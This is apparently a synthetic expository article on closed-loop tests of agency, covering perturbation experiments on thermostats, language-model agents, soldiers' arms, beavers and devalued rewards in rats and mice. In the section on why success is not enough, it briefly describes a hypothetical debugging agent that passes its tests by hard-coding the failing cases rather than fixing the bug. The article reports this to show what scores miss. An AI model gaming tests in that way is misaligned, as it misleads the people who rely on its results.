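# Closed-loop tests of agency: changing a system's goal, observations and actions to see whether it detects error and re-plans

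## Agents, feedback loops and perturbations

A closed-loop test of agency is an experiment on a system that acts on its surroundings and senses the results. The experimenter changes one part of this loop, such as the system's goal, what it observes or what its actions do, and checks whether its behaviour changes as an agent's would. Physiologists ran early versions on frogs in the nineteenth century. Engineers run similar tests on control devices, and researchers now run them on AI systems. They all want to know whether the system acts as it does because of what the action leads to, or whether it is following a routine that would have run anyway and happens to produce a useful result.

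### The loop

The loop has five parts. The environment is whatever lies outside the system and can respond to its actions, such as a room, a maze or the files on a computer. An observation is the information that reaches the system from the environment. The internal state is anything the system carries from one moment to the next that can affect its actions, such as a memory, a stored plan or the activations of a neural network. The goal is the result that the system's actions serve, whether a person set it or the system learned it. An action changes the environment, which then supplies the next observation.

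That return path closes the loop. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control-engineering textbook, describes the basic loop as sensing, computation and actuation. Engineers call a system closed loop when its parts connect in a cycle, and open loop when the cycle is broken.

A timer that runs a boiler for an hour each morning is open loop, because the temperature of the house doesn't affect when the boiler stops. A thermostat is closed loop, because it measures the temperature and switches the boiler on or off in response. On an ordinary morning both may bring the house to 20 degrees, so a single temperature reading would not show which device was in use. If someone opens a window, the timer still stops the boiler after an hour and leaves the house cold, while the thermostat keeps the boiler running.

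Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, met the same ambiguity in simulated walking robots. They drove each joint with an oscillator whose desired position at time *t* is

*q*(*t*) = *a* · sin(*θ*(*t*) + *φ*) + *b*,

where *a* is the size of the swing, *φ* and *b* shift it in time and position, and the phase *θ* advances at one speed while the leg swings and another while it bears weight. Nothing in the formula depends on what the robot senses, so a computer can work out every desired position before the robot takes a step. The oscillators nonetheless scored about as well as PPO, a standard method for training a neural network by trial and error, though below SAC, a stronger one. The perturbations told them apart. When the researchers added noise to one sensor, or froze its reading, the trained networks did worse and the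 oscillators did exactly as before. Random pushes did affect the oscillators.

A system whose behavior stays steady under a perturbation may be compensating for it, or may never have used the part that changed. It can also be unclear which loop is being tested. In these robots, the gait was open loop, but a small controller at each joint used feedback from that joint to turn the desired positions into torques.

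### Operational agency

AI researchers have no agreed definition of "agent". Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, notes that textbook writers complained of this in the 1990s. Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent: its actions have measurable, lasting effects on its environment, it pursues goals by planning over several steps, and it keeps an updated representation of its surroundings. Bent deliberately avoids the word "agency", which in philosophy and sociology suggests a capacity to act intentionally within a social or moral framework.

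Operational agency has a narrower, working meaning here: agency judged by how a system responds to specified interventions, with no claim about consciousness or fault. The term is not established, and lawyers may know it in another sense. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use it for a way of organising evidence in court, in which an AI system's observable features, such as its goal-directedness, help trace fault to the people who built or used it.

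Under these tests, agency is a matter of degree and depends on which interventions are used. A thermostat passes when someone opens a window, because it turns on the heating as the room cools. If the boiler fails, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat and has no alternative, whereas the people in the house might light a fire or call a plumber. Calling the thermostat an agent or a non-agent adds little to that description, and philosophers dispute whether such tests measure agency at all.

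The idea behind these tests appears in *The Principles of Psychology* (James, 1918), completed in 1890, which compares iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both move in a straight line when nothing is in the way, so it takes an obstacle to tell them apart. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it for ever, whereas Romeo climbs a wall or finds a way round it. James called this "the fixed end, the varying means".

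James's harder case was a headless frog. If an experimenter puts acid on its right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is cut off, the frog will often use the left one instead. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes concluded that the movement served a purpose, because a mere trigger mechanism would only have waved the right stump. But James reported that the stump does sometimes just wave, and that the frog's movements are nearly as regular as a jumping-jack's. He took the pursuit of ends by chosen means as the mark of mind, but conceded that a reflex such as shutting the eye against a cinder would also qualify if judged only by how well the action suits the situation. Tests of operational agency use the same kind of experiment without inferring a mind from the result.

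### Why success is not enough

The most obvious way to evaluate a goal-directed system is to measure how often it reaches its goal. For AI systems, this is usually done with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that are scored automatically. Many of the systems now being tested are language-model agents. In these programs, a language model chooses an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, then receives the result and uses it to choose the next action.

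Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, showed how misleading a benchmark score can be. One benchmark, τ-bench, includes deliberately impossible airline-service tasks, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. A good agent should look up the rules and refuse. But a program that had no goal, observed nothing and returned an empty response every time also got credit for these tasks. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

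Zhu and colleagues offer a checklist for repairing a faulty scorer. A deeper problem would remain after the repair, because different processes can reach the same result. Behavioural scientists call this equifinality, and Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, base their case for behavioural tests of AI agents on it. They imagine two agents asked to fix a bug, where success means passing all the supplied tests. Both agents pass, but Agent A does so by writing the failing cases into the code as special exceptions, while Agent B works out what class of bug lies behind them and repairs the algorithm.

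Their formal version starts with a policy *π*, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Let *M*(*π*) be its score, and *φ*(*π*) some property that matters and that the score does not directly reveal, such as its strategy or its robustness. If there are two policies with

*M*(*π*<sub>A</sub>) = *M*(*π*<sub>B</sub>) but *φ*(*π*<sub>A</sub>) ≠ *φ*(*π*<sub>B</sub>),

then *M* does not identify *φ*, and no number of further runs scored by *M* will help. What the evaluator needs is an additional test *B*, computed from what the agents do along the way, such that

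*φ*(*π*<sub>A</sub>) ≠ *φ*(*π*<sub>B</sub>) implies *B*(*π*<sub>A</sub>) ≠ *B*(*π*<sub>B</sub>).

For the debugging agents, Cherep and colleagues suggest examining the size, control structure and abstractness of the edits. Another test could perturb the finished code with new inputs that trigger the same class of bug. A's exceptions should fail on these inputs, while B's repair should hold.

Cherep and colleagues argue that even with separate scores for speed, cost and safety, two policies can match on every score and still differ in strategy. They add that a property can't be scored until someone finds a way to measure it. They do not object to ordinary benchmarks where the score does identify the property of interest.

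Their condition requires only that *B* differ whenever *φ* differs. A test that recorded every keystroke would come close to meeting it, but would also separate agents that differ only in typing style. A useful test must also give the same result when *φ* is the same, so the choice of controls matters as much as the choice of perturbation.

### Where to perturb, and what to record

An experimenter can perturb any part of the loop, which means deliberately changing that part while holding the rest as fixed as possible.

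| Part of the loop | Thermostat set to 20 degrees | Language-model agent booking a flight to Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Turn the dial to 17 | Tell the agent midway that the traveller needs Milan |
| Observation | Warm the sensor by hand | Make the search tool return last week's prices |
| Effect of actions | Rewire "heat" to run a cooler | Make the "book" command only reserve a seat |
| Environment | Open a window | Let the chosen flight sell out |
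| Internal state | Flip the stored on/off setting | Alter the agent's saved plan |

Watching without intervening is a poor substitute, and a closed loop makes it worse. A cold room switches the boiler on and the boiler warms the room, so in a record of both the influence runs each way. Cipresso (2026), in *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations*, proposes that psychologists borrow the engineers' remedy. A person has a hidden state *x*, the experimenter applies a chosen input *u*, and the person produces some observable output *y*:

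*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> ~ *Q*(· | *x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *u*<sub>*t*</sub>),  *y*<sub>*t*</sub> ~ *R*(· | *x*<sub>*t*</sub>).

*Q* describes how the next state depends, with some randomness, on the present state and the input *u*, and *R* describes how the output depends on the state. Cipresso argues that the causes of behaviour are hard to separate when nobody controls *u*. A model of the person becomes credible when it reproduces behaviour under perturbations that were not used to build it. A test of agency does not need a full model, but it still needs control over *u* to separate the causes of behaviour.

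After a perturbation, a test should separately record error detection, re-planning, recovery and the causal role of internal state. Error detection means registering that something differs from what was expected or wanted, as when the flight agent with the outdated prices registers that the checkout price does not match the search. Re-planning means choosing a new course because the old one no longer leads to the goal, such as trying another airline instead of submitting the same order again. Recovery means reaching the result that the system would have reached without the perturbation. The causal role of internal state has to be tested separately because an agent may write out a plan that has no influence on its actions, and showing that the plan drives them requires intervening on the plan.

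These results do come apart in practice. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study that injected faults into the tools of six language models, the variants trained to reason at length noticed fewer failures than their siblings and re-planned more, and recovered no better. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an agent that flips back and forth between two product pages although it already knows which product qualifies. An agent can get out of such a loop simply by carrying on with the task, without ever showing that it has diagnosed the mistake. (Recovery there means resolving the local error, which is less than completing the task.)

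Recovery also depends on the loop staying closed. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) covers agents whose model output was corrupted by a hardware fault. After a malformed tool call, some agents saw that the intended change had not happened and issued a corrected call. Depending on the model, agents still completed the task after 3.3% to 25.9% of such errors. When the fault made a model repeat one token until it hit its output limit, no agent recovered. That output contained no valid action, and the test environment ended the run.

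### Predictions and controls

Every closed-loop test starts with a hypothesis about the system's goal, and the experimenter must derive predictions from it before the experiment begins. For example, if the heating is meant to keep a room at 20 degrees, opening a window should make the heating run longer but leave the temperature nearly unchanged. Turning the dial to 17 should lower the temperature, while repainting the walls should affect neither the temperature nor how long the heating runs. The predicted effects therefore depend on which part of the loop the experimenter changes. A perturbation is informative only if a rival explanation, such as that the heating runs on a timer, predicts a different result.

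Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, turns both kinds of prediction into one number. A model must pick one of six permitted actions, and the experimenter fixes the expected action beforehand and keeps it out of the prompt. The score is

Pr(expected action | decisive change) − Pr(changed action | irrelevant change).

A model that takes the right new action after 90% of the decisive changes, but also changes its action after 60% of the irrelevant ones, scores 0.3 rather than 0.9, because the second rate is subtracted from the first. Jia claims only that a high score shows that the action follows the information that should decide it, not that the model has agency.

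The comparison then needs a clean run of the same task, with no perturbation. This matters more for language models than for thermostats, because a language model's behaviour varies from run to run. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two fault-free runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time, so if an agent matched its earlier result in 60% of perturbed runs, the fault would have had almost no effect. The models also reported problems in 26.8% of the trials that had none, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

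A clean run does not show whether any disturbance would have had the same effect, so the experimenter also adds a sham perturbation, a change that should make no difference to an agent with the supposed goal. For example, the flight agent's search tool might return correct prices in a different layout.

Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested whether agents answered questions by themselves or picked up a planted answer. Each question came in a clean version, one with an added source containing the right answer, and one with a matching source containing a wrong answer. The small model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 53.0% of the clean questions, 70.9% with the right answer added and 45.0% with the wrong answer added. The lower rate with the wrong answer shows that the gain came from the right answer and not from having another document to read.

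Luo and Peng's "sham" is not neutral, because a false answer can mislead an agent that is working properly. They note that the 25.9-point gap between the two planted versions mixes the benefit of the right value with the harm of the wrong one. A test of agency should also include a harmless change.

The test also needs to be checked on a system that is not an agent. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) warns that an external schedule can be mistaken for choice, and includes null cases to catch this error. The heating timer is such a case. It turns the heat on every morning, when the house is coldest, so a month of readings would show heat following low temperature as consistently as a thermostat's would. Putting the timer through the same procedure, with the same open window and the same scoring, shows how high a system with no feedback would score.

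## Disturbing a variable to see whether the system holds it steady

Opening a window to see whether the heating responds is an informal version of the test for the controlled variable. William Powers, an American control theorist, described the test in 1973, and the psychologist Richard Marken has developed it since. A controlled variable is a quantity that a system keeps near a reference value by acting against whatever would move it. The experimenter disturbs the quantity and measures how far it moves. If it moves much less than the disturbance alone would move it, and the system's actions explain the difference, the system is probably controlling it.

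### Purpose and feedback

The test goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow sought a definition of purpose that would cover both machines and animals. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as contact with some object. A torpedo that steers towards its target meets this definition. A clock does not, because its movement, though orderly, has no final condition, even though the clockmaker had a purpose in building it.

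A target-seeking torpedo steers by negative feedback. The gap between its course and its target determines the correction, and the correction shrinks the gap. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour that the margin of error controls in this way. Scientists had mostly given up on teleology because it seemed to need a future event to cause a present one. That problem doesn't arise here because the torpedo's present error causes the correction.

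The definition left a lot to the observer's interpretation, and its three proposers admitted that it was vague. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, objects that movement towards a goal can't be enough to make behaviour purposeful, because James's iron filings also move towards the magnet. That is a little harsh, since in the 1943 paper purposeful behaviour also requires signals from the goal. But the paper gave no way to find out whether such signals were at work, or what the goal was. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, complained that psychologists had made little of feedback theory in the decades since, partly because they dismissed it as a mere machine analogy. His test provides the procedure that the 1943 paper lacked.

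### The steps of the test

Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers, works through the example of a soldier standing at attention. An observer guesses that the soldier is controlling the angle of one arm, with straight down as the reference value. The observer then applies a disturbance, a sideways force of one kilogram. Physics predicts that this force would raise a limp arm to about 30 degrees from the vertical, but the soldier's arm moves only one degree. The result of the comparison is a ratio:

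observed change / predicted change = 1/30.

A ratio far below 1 counts in favour of the guess.

The observer still has to find out what is holding the arm. Powers attributes the resistance to the soldier's muscles, which push back with slightly less than a kilogram, but a strap tying the wrist to the belt would give much the same ratio. One check is to ask the soldier to relax the arm and then apply the force again. If the muscles were holding it, the arm will now swing out to 30 degrees, whereas a strap would still hold it.

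The last step is to try other guesses about what the system controls. A controlled variable can be any function *f* of the physical quantities around the system, and Powers recommends changing the definition of *f* until the ratio is as small as possible. For instance, the soldier might be controlling his arm's angle to the ground or its angle to his body, and tilting the platform under his feet would distinguish between the two.

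Disturbing a variable can quickly show that a system does not control it. A rat in a conditioning box presses a lever, which closes an electrical circuit that releases food. Powers points out that if the experimenter disconnects the circuit and delivers the food some other way, the rat does nothing to restore the current, so it is not controlling the current. The rat does push forward at once if a harness holds it back on its way to the lever, so its own movement is close to something it controls.

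The disturbance has to be weak and slow enough for the system to counteract. A force of fifty kilograms would move any soldier's arm, so it wouldn't show whether he was trying to hold it still. The disturbances should also vary in kind. For example, a boiler controlled by an outdoor thermometer can keep rooms at a steady temperature through a cold spell without measuring the temperature of any room, but it can't correct for an open window. In *You Say You Had a Revolution*, Marken (2009) has the experimenter continue until every disturbance that should move the variable has little effect on it, and even then treats the conclusion as tentative.

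### The beaver and the loudspeaker

Marken illustrates the test with a beaver building a dam. One guess is that the beaver is controlling the noise of flowing water, with silence as its reference value. To test this, the experimenter plays the sound of water through a nearby loudspeaker. The guess is wrong if the noise reaching the beaver rises and stays high. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise is gone, the experimenter keeps the guess and tries other disturbances.

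According to Marken, nobody had done this test systematically on dam building, but there are partial experiments. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson played the sound of running water to young beavers. Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build* describes how they built over the loudspeaker, even on a dry concrete floor. They built over it even when a clear pipe was silently draining water through their dam.

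The silent pipe is the most useful part because it separates the noise of a leak from the loss of water. But it doesn't show whether the beavers were acting to reduce the noise or whether the noise started a building routine that would have run to its end regardless. To find out, an experimenter could fade out the sound after a beaver has placed the first few sticks. The beaver should stop if it is controlling the noise and keep building if it is following a routine.

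Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, came closer to comparing rival variables. Hartman tested one young beaver, which did not respond systematically to changes in water level but tried hard to avoid flowing water. When Hartman separated the flow from its sound, the beaver avoided the sound too. This favours sound over water level, but avoiding a sound is different from damming a stream. Żurowski (1992), in *Building activity of beavers*, notes that Hartman's beaver fled to another den and never built anything in response to the sound.

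Żurowski also had field evidence against the noise hypothesis. He followed beavers reintroduced to two Polish lake districts, where they built 27 dams at 17 sites. People could hear flowing water at only one of those sites before the beavers built there. Along the river Krutynia he found many noisy obstacles but no dams. He concluded that beavers build mainly for the safety of deeper water and for safe access to winter food.

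Beavers may hear water that people can't, so the quiet sites don't rule out noise as the variable they control. The noisy stretches they left undammed are harder to explain if beavers want silence, but make sense if they want depth, because the river was already more than a metre deep. Beavers may control both, and Marken suggested noise "along with other variables".

### Why a controlled variable barely moves

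A simple loop shows where the small ratio comes from. Let *i* be the input that the system senses, *o* its output, *d* the disturbance and *r* the reference value. Suppose that every effect is proportional to its cause and that the loop has had time to settle. Two equations then hold at once:

*i* = *k* · *o* + *d*

*o* = *g* · (*r* − *i*)

The number *k* belongs to the environment: it is the amount by which one unit of output moves the input. The number *g* belongs to the system, and is the amount of output that one unit of error produces. If the reference value is 0, the second equation becomes *o* = −*g* · *i*. Putting that into the first gives

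*i* = −*kg* · *i* + *d*, so *i* · (1 + *kg*) = *d*, and *i* = *d*/(1 + *kg*).

If nothing opposed the disturbance, the input would move by *d*. The ratio of observed to predicted change is therefore 1/(1 + *kg*). The product *kg*, which engineers call the loop gain, measures how strongly the loop corrects an error. The soldier's ratio of 1/30 corresponds to a loop gain of 29.

Now let *g* = 99, *k* = 1 and *d* = 10. The input moves by only 10/100 = 0.1, and the output is −99 × 0.1 = −9.9. The output cancels 9.9 of the 10 units, and the remaining error of 0.1 produces that output. A system of this kind never removes the whole error, because with no error it would produce no output.

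The equations leave out time, which causes a problem if a computer evaluates them one after the other. With the output at zero, the input is 10, so the output becomes −990. That makes the input −980 and the next output 97,020, and the numbers keep growing. Powers fixes this by letting the output move only a fraction of the way towards its new value at each step. In this example, a fraction of 0.01 reaches the settled answer in one step, and any fraction above 0.02 makes the output swing more widely with each step.

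Physical systems can overcorrect in the same way. Rosenblueth and colleagues described patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient has a goal and uses feedback, but would fail a test that measured only whether the glass stayed steady.

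### The behavioural illusion

Suppose the environment changes so that each unit of output has half its former effect, while the system itself stays the same. With *k* = 0.5, the loop gain falls to 49.5, the input moves by about 0.2 and the output is about −19.6. The response to the same disturbance has roughly doubled. An experimenter who recorded only the disturbance and the response might conclude that the system had become twice as sensitive.

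The opposite mistake is just as easy, as these worked values for a disturbance of 10 show:

| System (*g*) | Environment (*k*) | Change in input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 0.1 | −9.9 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −19.6 |
| 999 | 1 | 0.01 | −9.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | −5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.3 | −6.7 |

Making the system about ten times stronger, which raises the loop gain from 99 to 999, changes its output by less than 1%. When the loop gain is high, the output is close to −*d*/*k*, which doesn't depend on *g*. Powers called this the behavioural illusion, in which a regular relation between stimulus and response can look like a law about the organism when it mostly describes the organism's surroundings. In Marken's example, a cyclist braking for a pedestrian squeezes the brakes harder on a wet road and seems to have become more responsive, although only the road has changed.

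Powers demonstrated the illusion with a simple tracking task. A practised participant used a control stick to keep a cursor level with the middle of a screen, while a computer added a slowly varying random disturbance that the participant could not see. The cursor typically strayed by about 2% of full scale. Powers then reprogrammed the link between stick and cursor so that the stick's effect was no longer proportional to its distance from its central position. At the edges of the screen, its total effect on the cursor was three times what it would have been at the rate used near the centre. Most participants noticed no difference, but the graph of their stick position against the disturbance now followed the inverse of the new function.

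The illusion depends on a high loop gain. In the last two rows of the table the gain is low, and doubling *g* raises the response by a third, so the response does carry information about the system. Powers nevertheless thought that the illusion undermined much of behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied how stimuli and rewards shape behaviour. The psychologist William Baum replied that behaviourists already treated behaviour and its consequences as a feedback system. The number of published experiments affected by the illusion depends on how many disturbed a variable that their subjects were tightly controlling, which can't be determined from the algebra.

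In another odd result, from tracking tasks, Marken reports that handle movements correlate at about −.99 with the disturbance, which participants can't see, and at close to zero with the cursor, which they can. He concludes that the cursor does not cause the movements, but blanking the screen would soon show that it matters. The correlation can be close to zero even if the cursor does cause the movements. Powers's data suggested that the position of the stick reflects the error accumulated over time, and a quantity need not correlate with its own running total.

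### Separating rival variables

Powers also used the stick to show how the test can pick out one variable among several. A participant saw four cursors, each with its own random disturbance, and chose one to hold still. The stick moved all four. For each cursor Powers calculated the variance to expect if the stick's movements had nothing to do with the disturbance, and compared it with the variance that he observed:

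*S* = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance).

Over long runs, the uncontrolled cursors scored close to 0. A controlled cursor typically scores between −4 and −9, meaning it strays a fifth to a tenth as far as chance would predict. An observer can therefore work out, without asking, which cursor the participant chose.

That was easy because each cursor had its own disturbance. In 2014 Marken took up a harder case, in which the candidate variables move together. A target moved up and down a computer screen at random, and participants used a mouse to keep a cursor level with it. The most obvious candidate for the variable they were controlling is the vertical distance between target and cursor, *t* − *c*, but another is the angle of the line between the two, arctan((*t* − *c*)/*s*), where *s* is the horizontal gap. Both variables are zero when the cursor is level with the target, and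 every movement of the target disturbs both.

Only the angle depends on the horizontal gap, so Marken varied the gap from 0 to 980 pixels (20 centimetres). Two participants each completed ten one-minute trials, with an easy and a difficult target at each of five gaps. They could not use the mouse to undo a change in the gap, so Marken could not measure resistance directly. Instead, Marken simulated one tracker that controlled distance and another that controlled angle, gave both the same target movements and compared their performance with the participants'.

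Both participants tracked less accurately as the gap widened. The angle model did too, because the same vertical error makes a smaller angle across a wider gap and so produces a weaker correction (a lower loop gain). The distance model performed about equally well at every gap. The squared correlation (R²) between human and simulated accuracy across the gaps, averaged over the two participants, was .99 for the angle model and .51 for the distance model.

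The R² of .99 measures only how closely the patterns of scores match. The angle model was much more accurate than the participants at every gap until Marken added random noise equal to 3% of its output range. He also revised the distance model, assuming that people overlook small vertical errors and that the range of errors they overlook grows with the gap. The revised model matched the participants' accuracy as well as the angle model with noise did, but it needed four extra parameters to set the width of that range, whereas the angle model had needed one extra parameter.

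The angle model and the modified distance model were now equally accurate, so their scores gave no basis for choosing between them, except a preference for the simpler one. Marken therefore compared the detailed movements of the cursor and found that the models made different errors. The angle model matched both participants' movements more closely, particularly at wide gaps. The modified distance model kept its cursor at a constant distance from the target, while the participants' cursors wandered around it.

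A poor fit may count only against one version of a rival model, and a good fit may come from the freedom to adjust the model. A distance model in which people correct errors less strongly across a wide gap would be harder to rule out than the one with the blind range. For small angles, arctan((*t* − *c*)/*s*) is almost equal to (*t* − *c*)/*s*, so this model predicts almost the same behaviour as control of the angle. More trials of the same task would hardly help, but a different task might. Participants could hold the cursor three centimetres above the target while the experimenter changed the gap. Those controlling distance should stay at three centimetres, and those controlling angle should move the cursor to restore the angle.

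### A thermostat and a marble

A thermostat passes the test. Suppose it is set to 20 degrees, and an open window would cool the room to 12 if the boiler were off. With the boiler working, the room settles at 19, so the temperature falls by one degree instead of eight, a ratio of 1/8. The boiler runs longer than it did before the window was opened, and if someone cuts off its fuel, the room cools to 12.

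Here too, the experimenter has to rule out rival variables. In Marken's example, an experimenter puts a heater next to the thermostat and sees the furnace cut its output. The same thing could happen if the device were controlling humidity, since warming air lowers its relative humidity. Running a humidifier would distinguish the two possibilities. If a lamp is placed beside the thermostat, the device keeps its own sensor at 20 degrees while the rest of the room goes cold. The controlled variable is therefore the temperature at the sensor, which matches the temperature of the room only when the sensor is well placed.

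A marble at the bottom of a bowl also seems to pass. If someone pushes it up the side and lets go, it rolls back and settles where it began. On a flat table it would have stayed where the push left it. If we use that as the prediction, the marble's ratio is close to zero, better than the thermostat's.

The mistake is to leave gravity and the slope of the bowl out of the prediction. Powers compares the observed change with what physics would produce without any behaviour by the system. Gravity and the slope would roll the marble all the way back, so there is no resistance left to explain. Gravity would also pull the soldier's arm back towards the vertical if it were limp, which is why a one-kilogram force would raise it only to about 30 degrees. The observer credits the soldier only with the resistance beyond that.

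Fitting a feedback equation to a marble in a bowl would not show that the marble isn't controlling its position. If a steady push holds the marble 10 millimetres from the centre of a shallow bowl, the same push holds it 0.1 millimetres from the centre of a bowl that curves a hundred times more sharply. The marble senses nothing and takes no action, but its displacement shrinks by as much as it would under a feedback loop with a gain of 99.

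Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, in which it does not. This helps separate the boiler, which burns fuel, from the marble, which rolls back on energy it got from the push. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy comes from the air, even though a soaring bird can hold a course by adjusting its wings. A more reliable check is to look for one part that senses the variable and another that acts on it, and then to break the connection between them. The marble has no such connection. In the heating system, cutting the wire from thermostat to boiler stops the control but leaves the room and the window as they were.

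### What steadiness leaves open

A system that passes this test has a feedback loop that holds the variable near a particular value, at least against the disturbances the experimenter tried. It detects error in the minimal sense that its output depends on the error, and it brings the variable back after a disturbance. A thermostat does both with a single action, so passing does not show that a system could find another way to control the variable if that action stopped working.

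Passing the test also doesn't show how the system stores its reference value. In a 1973 reply to Powers, the psychologist Hayne Reese objected that Powers had not given an adequate empirical definition of the "reference signal" inside the organism. Powers could say how to measure the reference value, which is the level of the variable at which the system makes no effort to correct it, but this measurement doesn't show whether anything inside the system represents that value.

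The variable can be more abstract than a temperature or an angle. Marken describes an experiment in which Powers asked people to keep the name of a particular US president on a screen while a disturbance changed it to earlier or later presidents. People used a handle to correct the name, and they had to remember the order of the presidents to know which way to push it. The test suits goals like this, which a person has to keep maintaining. It works less well for a goal that is finished once it is reached, such as posting a letter, because there may be no steady value to disturb along the way. Powers thought that much, and perhaps all, apparent goal-seeking came from a higher-level system changing lower-level reference values to maintain some other variable.

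His example of the soldier shows how that could work. An officer orders the soldier to point at a passing helicopter, and over several seconds the arm drifts upwards and sideways. If an observer briefly pushes the arm, it resists as firmly as before. The soldier is now controlling the direction of his arm relative to the helicopter by continually changing the reference value for the arm's position. An observer who expected a controlled variable to stay still would wrongly conclude from the drift that he had stopped controlling his arm.

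## Changing the goal

When the officer ordered the soldier to point at the helicopter, only the soldier's goal changed, yet he began to move his arm. An experimenter can test a system by changing its goal in the same way. If the system acts to achieve a goal, giving it a different one should change what it does, even when everything else stays fixed.

Suppose a system chooses its action *a* from its goal *g* and its context *c*, which covers everything it observes and remembers:

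*a* = *π*(*g*, *c*).

The experimenter keeps *c* fixed and replaces *g* with a new goal *g*′ that calls for a different action. A system that uses its goal will switch actions, while one that responds only to *c* will do what it did before. For example, in a room at 19 degrees, turning a thermostat's dial from 20 to 17 should stop the boiler. Turning it from 20 to 21 would not distinguish the two systems, because the boiler should run at either setting.

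### Devaluing the result of an action

Psychologists can't tell a rat to change its goal, so they change how much it wants the result of an action. After the rat has learned the action, they make the result less desirable and see whether the rat performs the action less. They call this outcome devaluation.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then made each rat dislike one of the foods by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the other food for the control group. When both groups could press the lever again, the experimental group pressed less.

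The control group matters because illness alone might make a rat less active. Both groups had been ill and had learned to dislike a food, so the difference in pressing had to come from the link between the lever and the disliked food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The result was the same whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or strictly alternating within each session.

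During the crucial test, pressing the lever produced no food, an arrangement psychologists call extinction. If the lever had still worked, a rat would have pressed it, got food that now disgusted it, and pressed less the next time. Even a rat with no idea what the lever did would have behaved this way, because a nasty taste just after a press discourages pressing. In extinction, the rat never gets the disgusting food after a press. If it still presses less than the control rats, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is now disgusting.

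*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) shows why this precaution matters. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, and in one session this earned them sugar solution. Half of them were given lithium chloride immediately afterwards, which made them ill. The others were given it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats that had been made ill immediately performed less of the second action, the one closer to the sugar, but no less of the first. When the sugar was later brought back, those rats soon performed less of both actions. Testing only with sugar available would have suggested that both actions already depended on how much the rats valued it.

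Their second experiment suggests why the first action had not changed. All the rats fell ill after earning the sugar, and then half of them tasted it again, away from the levers and chains. In the test, those rats performed the first action less often than rats that had tasted only water. On this account, a rat has to taste the food again to learn that it is now disgusting, and until then actions earlier in the sequence reflect the old value. Other experiments, by the psychologist Robert Rescorla, found that devaluation could affect behavior without a second tasting, so a second tasting is not always necessary. But a rat that keeps working for a spoiled food may not have found out that its goal has changed.

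A test in extinction has to be short because animals gradually stop pressing a lever that produces nothing. Continued pressing is also hard to interpret. Eder and Dignath (2019) point out in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* that an animal may press the lever to find out whether it still produces nothing.

### Two days of training or seven

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) used devaluation to separate goal-directed lever pressing from habit in 27 mice. They held each mouse's head still so that later studies could image the same brain cells from day to day. Pressing one lever produced a tone and some chocolate- or vanilla-flavoured nutritional drink, and pressing another did nothing. In the last stage of training, rewards became available after varying intervals averaging 30 seconds. Some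 mice spent two days on this stage and others seven.

Before each test, a mouse could drink as much as it liked for 45 minutes. On one test day it had the flavour it had been earning, and on the other it had the other flavour, which left it just as full without making the earned flavour less attractive. It then had ten minutes with the levers and no reward. The researchers calculated

devaluation index = presses on devalued day / (presses on devalued day + presses on valued day).

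A mouse that pressed 20 times on the devalued day and 80 times on the valued day would score 0.2, and a mouse that pressed equally often on both would score 0.5. Mice with two days of final training pressed reliably less after filling up on the flavour they had been earning (*p* < 0.0001), but mice with seven days showed no reliable difference (*p* = 0.63). The seven-day mice could presumably tell the flavours apart, since eight other mice drank more of one flavour after filling up on the other.

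All the mice pressed the same kind of lever for the same drink, and an observer watching them at the end of training would have had little reason to think that only some were pressing for its sake. The result of the test therefore belongs to an action with a particular history, and it would be a mistake to read it as a verdict on mice. The overtrained mice had not lost the relevant knowledge either. When the researchers temporarily silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region linked to habit, overtrained mice again pressed less for the devalued flavour. (Without that treatment, overtrained mice also kept pressing when each press delayed the drink, which is a change to what the action does.)

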